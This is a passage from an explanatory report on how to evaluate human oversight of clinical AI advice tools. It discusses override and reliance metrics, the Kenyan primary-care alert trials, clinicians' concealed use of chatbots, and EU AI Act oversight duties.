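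The hidden alerts also show that the share of red checks would have fallen somewhat without visible alerts. By the end of the study, the AI's first check was red in 35% of visits in the group that saw alerts, and its last check was red in 20%. In the group with hidden alerts, the share fell from 45–50% at the first check to 40% at the last, presumably because clinicians added information as the visit went on. Without this comparison, an evaluator would have credited the alerts with the first group's entire drop.

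Korom and colleagues point out that a high left-in-red rate could mean that clinicians missed the alerts, didn't read them or disagreed with them. Some clinicians filled in the record after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. An alert would then come too late to be of use, but the clinician would appear in the log to have kept the decision despite it.

Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, compared with 34% of those that ended with a green mark. The error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% whether the visit ended in red, yellow or green. The left-in-red rate is therefore some guide to the quality of treatment but not of testing. The physicians' ratings are also a rough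 standard, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22).

In a later trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23% if partly following the advice counts as acceptance, and about 80% if it counts as rejection.

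The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians had fully accepted or fully rejected the advice in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the unjustified responses must have been partial acceptances. Since the experts approved of most of the advice, they probably thought clinicians should have followed more of it. But the experts had not been present, and a clinician may have had good reasons that they did not record, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

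Clinicians in the trial wrote better notes with the AI, but patients did not clearly benefit. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated likelihood of failure was lower with the AI, but chance could explain either difference. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

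Another design avoids some of these problems by comparing the same clinician's work before and after advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient, which they could revise after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and rated the plans without knowing which had come first. Laboratory tests for common conditions were a further check. Researchers therefore have an unaided plan for every patient and a standard that doesn't depend on the health worker's notes. But the design requires a second examination, which few clinics could provide routinely, and asking for a draft may change how people use the feedback.

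### Uses that the log misses

Logs from one system also do not record what clinicians do outside it. *Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026), based on interviews with 29 people in various clinical roles, reports that they move between five orientations toward AI (withdrawn, concealed, selective, cautious and routine) rather than settling for or against it. Their orientation depends on the risk, their responsibility and the clinical situation. As it shifts, they change how much they use AI, how visible that use is and how much authority they give the AI.

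If a doctor's use of the tool is routine with one patient and withdrawn with the next, her average override rate doesn't describe either decision. Concealed use is a bigger problem for auditors, because a doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone leaves nothing in the hospital's log, and her decision will look unaided. Interviews can reveal such habits, but 29 people are too few to show how common the habits are, and the evidence is again self-reported.

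Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that clinical evaluations measure the wrong things even when the data are good. Most focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (TRAP). These measures suit a person who only accepts or rejects a prediction, but clinicians often use part of the advice, as they did with more than half of the Kenyan alerts. Advice that influences clinicians in an experiment may also be unnecessary at work if it appears only after they have entered the order.

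The AI's task may also be only a small part of the clinician's work. Wrong advice can only mislead in an experiment that ends with a diagnosis, but on a ward it might prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Clinicians also use AI in ways that a measure of reliance would not capture, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague.

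This position paper reports no new experiment. Its argument about partial use is convincing, and the Kenyan trial supports it. The argument about wrong advice is weaker, because wrong advice can also prompt needless tests, and evaluators would have to follow patients to find out which happens more often. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring trust and reliance, but in realistic settings, for example by letting radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. If a system mainly flags possible cancers, a hospital still needs to know whether its radiologists reject false flags.

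### Four families of measures

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes a broader set of measures for organisations that are introducing AI, grouped into four families:

| Family | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened? | Errors made although the person or the AI was right |
| Reliance and interaction | How did people use the AI? | How often they accept right and wrong advice |
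| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Right answers abandoned because of the AI |
| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Whether people do better with new cases or a new version of the AI |

Users X and Y from the earlier sections show how these measures work. On 90 of their 100 questions, either the user or the AI was right at first. Both scored 79, so each made 11 avoidable errors. A reliance measure separates them:

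reliance slope = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

X's final answers agreed with 75 of the AI's 80 right answers and 16 of its 20 wrong ones, a slope of 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14. Y's agreed with 70 of the right answers and 11 of the wrong ones, a slope of 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33. Unlike RAIR and RSR, the slope doesn't require a person's answer from before they saw the AI's advice, so it is easier to calculate at work. But someone still has to know which advice was right.

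The families of measures overlap. "AI-harm" in the safety family and "changed-to-wrong" in the reliance family both count people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. An organisation that reported both could appear to have two kinds of evidence when it had counted the same errors twice.

Lee says organisations can calculate many of the measures from logs of first decisions, AI recommendations and outcomes. However, many ordinary logs lack the first decision. When outcomes are late or expensive to establish, Lee suggests checking a sample or using substitutes, such as how often staff disagree with the AI or refer a case to someone senior. Checking a sample is much safer, because a low rate of disagreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Lee did not test the framework in a trial, so it is not yet known which measures would reveal problems in a hospital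 early enough to act on them.

### The duty of human oversight in EU law

Some organisations will soon need such evidence for legal reasons. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

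These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

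Like the FDA's condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation, Article 14 is mainly about what the system makes possible. It doesn't set a minimum override rate or require proof that someone checked each case. An organisation that wants to know whether oversight works could still collect evidence on each ability:

| Ability | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Staff attended a course | Staff can name the kinds of case it gets wrong, and its record agrees |
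| Remain aware of automation bias | Staff saw a warning | Staff reject wrong advice in practice cases and still accept right advice |
| Interpret the output | Staff have a manual | Staff can explain what a score means for a particular patient |
| Override the output | The screen has an override button | Staff do override it, and say they have the time and authority to do so |

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these to show. Participants in the spacecraft experiments knew that the aid could fail, and many still accepted its false diagnosis. A bank could warn every loan officer about automation bias and still have no evidence that the warning made a difference. Practice cases test behaviour directly, which is more than the words "remain aware" strictly require.

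Workers' ability to override the AI is easier to establish. The Allegheny workers rejected a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval, which is good evidence that they could refuse the AI's advice. If they had rejected none, an organisation would have to talk to them to find out whether they agreed with every label or were afraid to ask for approval.

### When staff know about the log

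People whose work is monitored may change what they record if they know what is being counted. Penda showed each clinician who saw the alerts how often their visits ended with a red alert still showing (the "left-in-red" rate) and how they ranked among colleagues. The alerts were based only on the written record, so a clinician could clear one either by treating the patient differently or by writing more.

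The results fit a mixture of the two. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. The physicians who counted these errors saw only the record, so clinicians may have asked patients more questions or written down more of what they already asked. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

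By the end of the study, the clinicians with the lowest left-in-red rates had reached zero. Zero may not be the right target, because the experts in the later trial considered about 4% of the red-alert advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician who wants a perfect rate has a reason to follow that advice too. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end, so the rankings did not motivate everyone.

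Lee recommends aggregating and anonymising the data where privacy is a concern. This makes it harder to punish individuals, but also harder to find a doctor who accepts every suggestion and needs help. A hospital could show managers only department figures and show individual figures only to the doctor concerned. If it uses the log for discipline, some doctors may turn to a chatbot on their own phones, and the hospital will not know what they asked or whether they checked the answer.
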